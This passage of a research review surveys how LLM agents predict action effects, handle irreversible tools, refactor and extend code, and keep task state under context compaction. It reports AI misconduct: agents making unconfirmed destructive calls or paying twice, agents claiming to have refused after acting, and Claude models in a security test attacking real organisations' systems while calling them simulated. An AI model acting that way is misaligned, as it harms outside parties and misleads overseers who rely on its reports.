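Notes giving the true outcomes raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, while notes giving the models' own predictions changed it by between -1.2 and +0.1 points. The models were using the notes, since shuffled ones made their choices clearly worse, but their own predictions contained little that improved the choice.

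A wrong prediction can lead an agent to choose a worse action, as happened in one of Llama's decisions. The agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp, and it was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD. Without notes on what each action would do, it gave its highest score, 7.34, to taking the CD, which was the right move. It gave 6.82 to going to the garbage can, although it was already there and the game would have replied "Nothing happens." The model predicted that this useless move would bring it to the can, where it would see the CD. With that prediction noted beside the move, the move's score rose to 7.47 and it became the top choice. With the game's true reply there instead, the score fell to 5.04.

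Llama often made this kind of mistake, predicting success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions, including all 209 moves to a place where the agent already stood. The larger models predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but they seldom chose such actions even without notes (in 3.7 and 2.6 per cent of decisions). They correctly predicted failure in more than 80 per cent of the cases where they already rated the impossible action lowest, and so least needed the prediction, but in only 62 per cent of the others. Predictions from a better-informed model did help Llama, whose accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it received Qwen's.

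The accuracy gap between true and self-written outcomes overstates how much the models could gain by predicting better, because some true outcomes include information no model could predict, such as what is in an unopened drawer. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open something the agent had never seen, and the true outcome raised accuracy on these by 18 to 21 points. When Chen and Chen hid the newly visible objects and left only whether and how the action worked, the gain for the two larger models shrank to about 2.5 points, which is closer to what better prediction could add.

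### Why whole episodes still improved

The results changed when agents played complete games. Chen and Chen ran the two larger models on 134 unseen games of up to 40 steps each. Qwen solved 81.3 per cent when it rated its candidates without notes and 90.3 per cent with its own predictions, about the same as with true outcomes (88.8 per cent). Yet most of the detail in its predictions was wrong. When it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in an unvisited place, the object was there only 32 per cent of the time, though this was twice the rate for first visits without notes.

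The predictions helped partly by reminding the agent where it had been. In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without predictions, it visited shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then went through all twelve shelves again and never finished the task. With predictions, it expected to find a watch at an armchair and on a dresser. The armchair had none, and the agent never visited the dresser, which did have one, but it searched other likely places and found a watch in a drawer. Across all the games, predictions cut the share of moves that returned to a place already visited from 39 to 32 per cent.

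A note that contained no prediction produced two thirds of the improvement, raising Qwen's success rate to 87.3 per cent. It repeated what the agent had last seen at the destination, or stated that the agent had never been there. Chen and Chen infer that a bare command such as "go to shelf 3" makes the model search its history for information about shelf 3, whereas a note puts that information beside the command. The model had less history to search in the single decisions, because half of them came within the first three steps of a game.

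Some of the recall note's benefit may come from restoring lost information, though. Qwen's prompt showed at most the last ten steps, so by the time it started its second round of the shelves, the first visits had dropped out of the prompt. A recall note could bring those observations back, but Qwen's own predictions could not, since it wrote them from the same ten steps.

The evidence that lookahead itself helps is weaker for Gemma. Its own predictions raised its success rate from 70.9 to 76.9 per cent, but it reached 77.6 per cent when it took the first action it thought of, without rating any candidates. Chen and Chen ran each condition only once, and Qwen had its reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before acting may already produce the reminders that the predictions provide.

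### When looking removes an option

Opening a drawer in ALFWorld uses a step but never does damage, and agents generally treat reading as safe. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether they notice when reading has consequences. In its 60 small story worlds, an agent can read some records and then travel back in time once to change what happened. Reading has no consequences under one rule, but under the other, which Zhang calls the lock rule, whatever the agent has read stays true, so the agent can't change it.

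In one world, a troupe can perform its dragon dance only if the dragon's head went onto the van on Saturday and the troupe gathers at the right gate. The head gets left behind 7 times in 10, and the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can go back and load the head. It can also read a parade notice that names the gate and look at a photo, taken after the van left, that shows whether the head stayed in the hall.

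An agent that reads only the notice can load the head, send the troupe to the right gate and succeed every time. If it looks at the photo under the lock rule, there is a 70 per cent chance that it sees the head on its stand and can no longer load it. Looking therefore reduces the chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent. It also has no benefit, because loading the head is the right change whatever the photo shows.

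Thirty of the worlds contain a trap like the photo. In another 15, the agent needs to read a record that locks nothing it has to change, and in the last 15 the record locks something but is still worth reading. An agent that avoided traps by reading less would therefore fail in other worlds. Zhang ran five models through 20,520 episodes under various instructions. The table shows how often the models read the trap in the 30 trap worlds and how often they succeeded under the lock rule. The best possible player succeeded 91 per cent of the time under that rule.

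| Model | Trap read, reading harmless | Trap read, lock rule | Success, lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule. After a trap read blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it in about two fifths of such episodes, but only when no plan could still succeed, and it nearly always predicted in its replies that the attempt would fail. All three also kept reading most of the records they needed.

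In a world about a calligraphy exhibition, Haiku halved its chance of success by looking at a photo, though it had worked out nearly everything it needed to avoid the mistake. The scrolls had to be framed and the wall had to be booked, and the agent could fix only one of the two. Haiku wrote that getting the scrolls framed would succeed about 6 times in 10, since that was the chance that the wall was already booked. It also wrote that if the framer's photo showed unframed scrolls, the task would fail whatever it did. The photo shows framed scrolls only 3 times in 10, so looking first lowers the chance of success from about 6 in 10 to about 3 in 10. Haiku never compared the two numbers.

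Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rule, that reading a record can make some changes impossible, cut the three models' trap reads by between a third and a half. Putting the same reminder under every record, which gave no clue about which one to avoid, cut the rates to 3 per cent for Haiku, 6 for Luna and 1 for Sonnet. Notes that named exactly what each record locked worked no better for these models. They could evidently work out what a record would lock, but often didn't without a reminder when choosing. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

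The time-travel rule is artificial, since looking at a photo doesn't really fix the past. Reading before acting is usually good practice, so the results may show only that a sound habit is hard to suspend under a strange rule. Software has some comparable cases, such as links to a password that work only once and message queues that delete a message as soon as a program reads it. But those links don't come with the rule written out, so an agent would have to know it already, and no experiment here tests whether it does. The percentages also depend on wording. When Zhang rephrased the lock rule, Sonnet's trap reads rose by another 21 points.

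This objection applies less to the reminder's effect than to the rates, because the worlds and the rule stayed the same and only the reminder changed. It is still unclear whether such a reminder would make agents too cautious. Zhang didn't test the version placed under every record in the worlds where a record locks something but is still worth reading.

### Which actions cannot be undone

Ordinary tools come with no printed rule, so the agent has to rely on its own knowledge of what they do. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this in a simulated office where every tool has a label for its effect. A tool may only compute something, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or make a change that nobody can undo. The label depends on the consequence, so sending an email belongs to the last group even though it only adds a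 message to a mailbox, because the recipient will have read it.

The model had instructions to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, but it didn't see these labels, so it had to work out which actions were irreversible. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, which suggests that it judged irreversibility by whether something disappeared.

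Training on correct examples removed the violations for the office tools. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over poorly to a simulated shop, whose tools the model had never seen. In the shop, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, and two trained versions did so 24 and 37 times. In some runs, the model paid without asking, then paid again when the user complained about the wording of its reply. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training had tied the habit to the tools' names. When they trained the model with the labels visible and some of the tools renamed, the count fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

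A label might do more for a model that hasn't learned such habits. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added these labels to the descriptions of 128 functions from a widely used test of tool use, without telling the models to use the labels. They made no measurable difference to how many conversations any of the eight models completed. Destructive calls that the user hadn't asked for fell slightly for three models and rose for five.

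The same benchmark shows that models hardly ever ask for permission before a destructive call. Of 712 conversations that required such a call, no model completed more than 6 with the user's confirmation for every one. This is weak evidence that the models misjudged the calls, because the user had requested those actions and might find the extra question annoying. Stronger evidence comes from destructive calls that the user had not requested. When the function a task needed was missing, several models used a destructive one instead, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls in 200 conversations.

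People don't fully agree on what is destructive either. Two humans and two language models labelled the functions for *CAREFUL-Bench*, and they were unanimous on 38 of the 49 that change anything. Both models counted overwriting a file's contents as deletion, but neither human did. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared the marks on a larger collection of tools with their own draft ratings of how reversible each tool's effects are. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools.

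Both experiments tested Claude Haiku 5.5. Zhang's reminder nearly eliminated its trap reads, but the marks barely changed its unrequested destructive calls, which fell from 201 to 193. The reminder stated a consequence for the task at hand, whereas a mark only classifies the tool. Where the warning appears may also matter.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found that three models used a warning much more reliably when it came with a search result than when it was in the search tool's description. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match, but the search returns only one. Without any warning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra took the irreversible action in at least 93 per cent of runs across 16 tasks of this kind. They did so in 38 to 81 per cent of runs when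 the tool's description included a warning that it returned only the first match, and in at most 14 per cent when the search result included a note that others might match.

Agents do respond to reversibility when a tool states it. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a version of the task in which the action could be undone, those that had held back acted more often. Acting first is reasonable here if the agent then tells the user about the second reservation while the first can still be restored. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those runs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse pattern, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

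An agent may also understand the main effect of an action but miss its side effects. In a task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11, and the meeting includes people from another company. Some agents moved the meeting but also sent those people new invitations, which the user hadn't asked for. Eleven models from early 2026 caused such side effects in 6.5 per cent of runs on tasks like this. The benchmark counts any unrequested change as a violation, although some users would have wanted the invitations.

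Models also seem to judge the direction of an effect better than its size. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, for example a humidifier in a dry room. If $v$ is the room's distance from normal humidity and $m$ is the change the tool makes, the benefit is

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|.$$

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a slightly dry room ($v = -1$) leaves it slightly damp, so the benefit is $\Delta U = 1 - 1 = 0$. The models approved such actions about as often as helpful ones, and they were no more likely to approve an action with a benefit of 3 than one with a benefit of 1. They approved fewer actions when the tool worked in the wrong direction or the room was already normal. The models were answering single questions about physical objects, but an agent can make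 the same error with software, for example when a project-wide rename also alters `get_total_weight`.

### Mistaking real effects for simulated ones

Even a correct prediction won't restrain an agent that believes its actions have no real effects. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security tests, Claude models gained access to the systems of real outside organisations. The people running the tests had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The question is what the models did as evidence built up against what they had been told.

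In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real at about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation at 72 per cent of actions and did not address whether they were real at the rest.

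Part of this gap may arise because the separate copies got a direct question about one piece of evidence. The Qwen models likewise identified a lock correctly when asked about it, then issued a command that ignored it. But Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, shortly after the model had committed to a harmful plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might do so. Later, the figure fell close to zero.

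Misjudging the evidence explains only part of what the model did. When Anthropic edited the history to strengthen the signs that the system was real, the model wrote far more often that it might be real (88 per cent of the time at one point, up from about 11), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live made the model abandon the route it had chosen, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to both recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence.

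A reminder worked here too, as long as it was recent. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the context ended with a message restating which systems the task covered, and in 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed that message.

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation to test newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Whenever the newer models took such actions, they had first said that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they were wrong.

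## Software changes that build on the agent's own earlier work

In most of the experiments on prediction, an action's effects appeared immediately, but in software they often appear only when a later change relies on the earlier one. In the rename, the agent's edit to `orders.py` determined what `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py` had to contain. Over a longer project, the agent's choices also affect work that nobody has requested yet. If it stores every price as a whole number of euros in the first week, a request in the third week to show cents may force it to rewrite much of the program.

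### Edits that depend on each other

RefactorBench, which Gautam and colleagues published in March 2025, tests whether agents can make several edits that have to agree with one another. Each of its 100 tasks requires the agent to restructure code in one of nine popular Python projects, which have about 2,300 files on average. The agent must change 2 to 31 files per task, about four on average. A program then parses the finished code, without running it, and checks several points, such as whether a certain file imports a renamed function.

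One task resembles the rename of `get_total`. The agent has to rename `send_from_directory`, a helper function in the web framework Flask, to `send_from_directory_helper`, but people who build websites with Flask must still be able to use the old name. In a successful run, the agent changed the definition in `helpers.py` and then edited four other files. In the last of these, it wrote an import line that loads the function by its new name and lets the rest of the file keep using the old one.

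The researchers had checked that GPT-4o could make each core edit when given the file and a summary of the change. An agent that fails is therefore more likely to have missed a file or made edits that don't fit together than to have been unable to write the code.

GPT-4, running in a coding harness called SWE-agent, completed 22 per cent of the tasks from instructions of about 20 words. A proficient developer with the same instructions and five minutes per task completed 87 per cent. Longer instructions that named the files to change raised GPT-4's score to 27 per cent, and vaguer ones lowered it to 12 per cent. None of the agents completed a task that required changes to more than six files. In one failed attempt, on a web framework called FastAPI, the agent renamed a function but did not import the new name in a file that needed it. The result passed four of the five checks.

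Gautam and colleagues also took sets of three tasks from the same project that the agent had solved one at a time, and gave it each set as a single job. The agent failed every job. This is limited evidence that it couldn't combine its own work, because its results varied from run to run and the sample was small, since it had solved only 27 tasks across the nine projects with the instructions used here. If the agent had a 60 per cent chance of solving each task a second time, it would complete all three in about 22 per cent of attempts, even if combining them made none of them harder. If there were five such jobs, it would then fail all of them about 30 per cent of the time.

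### What the agent could no longer see

The harness caused part of the failure. To save space, SWE-agent showed the model the output of only its last five actions, while the average run took 58. If the agent searched for every use of a function at its third step, the results were gone by its ninth. The model could have searched again, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the failure, but a low score here doesn't establish that the model ignored information it could see.

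The edit tool also caused trouble because it rejected edits that left errors in a file. A change across several files often has to leave the code broken partway through, as the rename did after its first edit. Of the runs that Gautam and colleagues classified, 78 per cent hit an error while editing. A typical rejection added about 1,470 tokens to the context, and some agents dealt with the error and then ended the run without finishing the original task.

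To help the agent keep track, the researchers added a list of its past edits after each observation, with entries such as "Edited helpers.py at lines 514:514". The version they tested also included parts of earlier observations. Success rates rose by a relative 43.9 per cent, averaged over the three kinds of instruction. That would raise a score of 22 to about 32, so most tasks would still fail. The number of individual checks passed rose by 71 per cent.

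The list may have helped because it restored information that the harness had removed, or because the model no longer had to reconstruct its edits from a long history. The researchers didn't test an agent that could see its full history but had no list, which would have separated these explanations. The two versions may also have used different models, since the paper's text gives GPT-4o for the version with the list, but a caption gives GPT-4 for both.

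A simpler test from the same paper shows that an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, had trouble tracking changes even when the prompt contained all the information it needed. The model received a list of 15 products, each marked "Likes", "Dislikes" or "NA", followed by up to 50 changes, such as setting the laptop to "NA", and had to write out the final list. Over 125 random starting lists, its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the number of changes grew.

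Newer models probably no longer have that difficulty, at least with changes of this kind. Each change overwrites the previous value, as in the second level of StateBench, where the frontier models of autumn 2026 did well. The main results are just as dated, since Gautam and colleagues first presented them in 2024. A later version of SWE-agent with GPT-4o scored about the same, at 21 per cent on the short instructions, but reasoning models solved many more tasks in preliminary runs.

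### Extending a program the agent designed

In RefactorBench, the agent changes code that experienced programmers have organised. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. They published the benchmark in March 2026 and later added newer models. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification that describes only how the program must behave, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself. The agent never sees the tests.

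One of the problems is to build a tool that searches source code. The user supplies a folder and a list of rules, and the tool prints every match.

| Checkpoint | New requirement | Consequence for the existing program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find fixed phrases or text patterns in Python files | The agent chooses a design |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | Code that assumes Python has to change |
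| 3 | Find code by its structure, with placeholders for parts that vary | Comparing plain text is no longer enough |
| 4 | Select code with more detailed rules and fix matches automatically | The program has to edit files, and two fixes may conflict |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java | Every part that depends on the language has to cover three more |

At the first checkpoint, the quickest solution is a loop that opens each Python file and searches its text. At the third, a rule might be `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code, so the program must now recognise the structure of code in three languages. An agent that has kept its language-specific code in one place can add the parsers there, but one that has scattered assumptions about Python through the program has to find and rewrite them at the second checkpoint and may have to do so again at the fifth.

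The agent can't know at the start that these requests are coming, so a simple first version isn't necessarily a mistake. The test is whether it reorganises the program once the need is clear. One agent instead kept adding cases to the function `find_matches_in_file`, which by the fifth checkpoint was 117 lines long and contained the logic for every kind of rule.

### What a failed checkpoint means

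Orlanski and colleagues report three scores. A checkpoint counts towards the strict score if the program passes every test for that checkpoint, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score requires only the behaviour that the current specification states or shows explicitly. Among the 15 models in the paper, GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3 per cent. No agent completed any of the 36 problems.

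Newer models have hardly improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, listed the following percentages on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 |
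| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 |

The best strict score rose from 29 checkpoints to 32. The leaderboard didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but the table gives no reason to expect a slightly newer model to do very differently.

The strict score of one in six, which counts only checkpoints where every test passes, old and new, understates how often agents can extend their own programs correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed every new test at 62 checkpoints. It also passed every older test at 32 of these, but failed at least one at the other 30. Some of these failures may be regressions, in which the agent broke a feature that had worked. Others may be errors that the agent made at the first checkpoint and never fixed, and one such error is enough to fail every later checkpoint on the strict score.

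An agent often has no way of finding such an old error. Each checkpoint starts a new session with the code from the previous one but not the conversation, and the new specification doesn't repeat the old requirements. If at the first checkpoint the agent overlooked a rule about sorting the results and didn't save the specification among its files, it can't discover later that the rule existed. It can recover many of its design decisions by reading the code, but not what the user originally asked for.

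The isolated score leaves out those old tests and is still low, partly because the hidden tests cover special cases that the agent has to infer from the specification. An agent can miss such a case at the start of a project, before it has any earlier work to track.

The change over time is better evidence that agents have trouble with their earlier work. Averaged over the models in the paper, the share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The rate for the hidden tests of detailed functionality fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 per cent. Poor early designs could explain these changes, but so could harder specifications at the end. To measure how much damage the agent's own design did, the experimenters would have to give it the same late checkpoint with a well-designed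 program to start from.

### Starting from correct code instead

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, and in each round a simulated user asks for a new feature, corrects something or reverses an earlier request. In one condition, the agent works through the rounds in order. The files and the conversation carry over, so the agent can see the earlier requests. Tests after each round check every requirement that still applies, and the task stops at the first failure. The agent gets four attempts at the whole task and earns credit for a round if any attempt passes it. In the other condition, the agent gets one attempt at a single round, starting from a reference program that correctly implements all the earlier rounds.

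| Agent | Continuing its own work | Starting from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% |

Shen and colleagues read the gap, which was between 22 and 40 points for most of the 13 agents, as a sign that following one instruction well isn't enough to keep a growing program working. However, stopping at the first failure would produce a gap even if an agent found its own code just as easy to extend as the reference. Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 has a 76.7 per cent chance of passing each round, whatever code it starts from. It then passes the first $i$ rounds with probability $0.767^i$, so its average score for one attempt at a task with nine rounds, close to the average length, is

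$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} 0.767^{\,i} \approx 0.33.$$

Four attempts would raise this to about 69 per cent if their outcomes were independent, but wouldn't raise it at all if the agent failed the same rounds every time. The actual score of 54 per cent is between these two figures, so the gap by itself doesn't show that agents find their own code harder to work with.

The rankings are slightly better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when starting from the reference programs but third when it had to continue its own work. The stopping rule alone wouldn't normally reverse the order, but with 26 tasks, chance could. A cleaner test would compare next-round success between agents that had just passed a round with their own code and agents starting from the reference.

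The failures that Shen and colleagues examined suggest that agents had trouble building on their earlier work. Weaker agents tended to miss requirements in the first few rounds. Stronger ones got further, then failed because they lost track of which requirements still applied or broke features that had worked. By the fifth round, the pass rate across all agents was less than half the first-round rate. These agents still had access to the conversation, except for anything the harness may have shortened, so they had a better chance of recovering the old requirements than agents in SlopCodeBench did.

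### Regressions in existing projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together deliver one piece of functionality. Some milestones depend on others, so the agent works through them in an order that puts prerequisites first. It starts from a real release and always continues from its own version of the code.

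The researchers tested 12 models in four harnesses. Models that scored over 80 per cent on isolated tasks reached at most 38 per cent here, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. No model fully completed more than 13.4 per cent of the milestones. The score combines recall (how much of the new functionality works) with precision (how well the agent avoids breaking things). Recall kept growing as the work went on because agents added features at a steady rate, but precision levelled off because they didn't prevent regressions.

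This is roughly what shallow integration would look like on a large scale. The agents wrote competent new features but paid too little attention to how these affected old ones. When an agent left a regression unrepaired, later milestones that relied on the broken part failed too, and eventually new errors accumulated faster than the agent could fix them. Some of the low score therefore comes from inherited errors, as in the chains of tool calls where one wrong value made every later call wrong. The agents that lasted longest explored the existing code before changing it and tested their changes systematically, though this doesn't establish that those habits caused their success. All of these models are older than the ones at the top of Snorkel AI's leaderboard, so the exact figures may be out of date.

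Two related benchmarks measure parts of this. *SWE-EVO* (2025) asks an agent to turn one release of a project into the next. The change is large, but the agent starts from human-written code and makes only one update. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests 12 models on 61 tasks and keeps the files and the conversation between stages. Besides the final result, it records whether the agent took up a new requirement, whether it completed a repair and whether it preserved what had worked before. A strict pass rate combines all three.

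### Measuring how the code deteriorates

A program can pass its tests and still become harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues measure this with two numbers that don't depend on the tests. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable the program uses only once. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions.

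Erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop typically adds 1. The researchers give every function $f$ a mass that also takes account of its length,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}(f)},$$

and define erosion as the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

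$$E = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{complexity}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

For example, a program might have three functions. One has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is $20 \times \sqrt{100} = 200$. The other two each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so each has a mass of $5 \times \sqrt{25} = 25$. Only the first function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is its share of the total mass, $200/250 = 0.8$.

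Suppose the agent splits the large function into four pieces and spreads all 19 of its branches evenly among them. No piece then has a complexity above 6, so erosion falls from 0.8 to 0, whether or not the program has become easier to read.

Erosion rose during a problem in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. For example, in `forge`, a command-line program for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped the standard tool and was reading seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each, although one shared function could have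 handled them all.

### Comparison with human projects

Programs tend to get more complicated as they grow, whoever writes them. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from each project's history. Average erosion was 0.34 in the latest versions of the human projects and 0.68 across the agents' checkpoints. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the human histories. It typically grew by 0.005 per sampled commit in the human projects and by 0.026 per checkpoint for the agents.

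The rates are hard to compare because the steps differ in size. A checkpoint usually adds a substantial feature, whereas a commit may correct one line. Neighbouring commits in the sample can also be years apart in one project and days apart in another. The difference in level is more convincing, though the comparison is between young programs built by a single agent and projects that people have maintained and reviewed over time. The developers also knew why they had made their earlier decisions, while each agent returned to its code with no memory of writing it. No human programmers worked on the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

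Verbosity has fallen in the newest models, but erosion hasn't clearly declined. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average of 0.19 and well below the average of 0.44 for agents in the original paper. Its erosion is 0.56, still well above that of the human projects. Erosion in other recent models ranges from 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

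### Does erosion cause the failures?

Agents write less eroded code when asked to. When Orlanski and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and similar faults, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But its strict score fell from 29 checkpoints to 18, and in most cases the code still deteriorated as the program grew.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents feedback while they worked. After each change, the harness measured the functions the agent had just edited, listed those with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. Control agents received the same general instructions just as often, but without measurements. The researchers ran four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. The table gives erosion at the end.

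| Model | Reminder only | Complexity reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

The reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38 compared with no message, and it accounted for most of the improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5. These agents could evidently reorganise their code but often didn't do so unprompted. Similarly, Zhang's models could work out what a record would lock but needed a reminder to use that information.

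Removing the erosion did not raise the number of tests passed, which is evidence against eroded code being a major reason for the failures at later checkpoints. The share of hidden tests passed was 1.7 percentage points lower for agents that received reports on both complexity and test coverage than for agents that received only the reminder, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher. A different statistical analysis suggested a small but real loss. Erosion also did not predict failure in the original runs. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was -0.018, compared with -0.212 for the number of lines in the program.

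The experiment doesn't rule out problems with the agents' designs, because the reports may have changed the measured erosion more than the designs themselves. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference in erosion remained, so much of the reduction had come from splitting large functions. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching fell by 14 to 21 per cent for those models. Other kinds of bad early decisions, such as scattering assumptions about Python through a search tool, could remain after these changes and cause failures later.

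Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, where a tangled function is harder to change safely. The programs in SlopCodeBench are too small to test that. The researchers propose a new benchmark with long sequences of change requests, to compare how later changes turn out in code written with the feedback and in code written without it.

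## Keeping a record of the task outside the model

In SlopCodeBench, every checkpoint started a new session, so an agent that hadn't saved its first specification could not get it back. An agent can also lose its instructions within a single session if the task becomes too long for the context window.

### What a shortened history leaves out

The simplest harness drops the oldest text when the context is full. In the rename, the search result that listed the three callers would be among the first text it dropped.

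Most long-running agents use compaction instead. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the harness pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the history, replaces the history with the summary and lets the agent continue. Harnesses often do this well before the context is full, because models make worse use of a long context than a short one, an effect researchers call context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that after compaction, anything the summary omitted no longer reaches the model.

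*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes problems with two ways of timing when an agent's context is compacted. If the harness waits until the context is nearly full, the model works among outdated and mistaken text for many steps. If it compacts at fixed intervals instead, it may do so in the middle of a subtask and erase details that the agent still needs.

A summary can lose the user's constraints, other instructions or the reasons for earlier decisions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites earlier findings that users' constraints often don't survive. The agent may have no way of noticing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that errors in a summary can't be detected from the compacted context alone. If the summary of the rename lists all callers as updated when two still need updating, nothing else in the context contradicts it, so the agent has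 no particular reason to open the files and check.

### Writing down the current state

An agent can also write down the current state of its task, rather than only shortening the history. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) tested an early version of this idea, mainly on ALFWorld, the household simulation. Before each action, the model restates its goal, its location, what it is carrying and where it has been. With GPT-3.5, this raised the success rate to 77 per cent, from 64 per cent for an ordinary ReAct agent. The states the model wrote down were correct 88 per cent of the time.

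Most of the benefit on ALFWorld seems to come from repeating the goal. Averaged over five open models, ReAct succeeded in 58 per cent of games. Adding the state left that figure unchanged, adding the goal raised it to 65, and adding both raised it to 66. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, adding the state helped more than adding the goal. Success rose from 23 per cent to 34 with the state, 30 with the goal and 31 with both.

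StateAct keeps its notes in the ordinary context. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent choose its actions based on a maintained statement of its beliefs, not the raw history. Their system, PoS, stores the relevant objects, their conditions and how they relate, each with a source and a confidence level. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to achieve. For the rename, PoS might record that `invoice.py` calls `get_total`, that the agent doesn't know whether any tests do, and that `invoice.py` still needs the new name.

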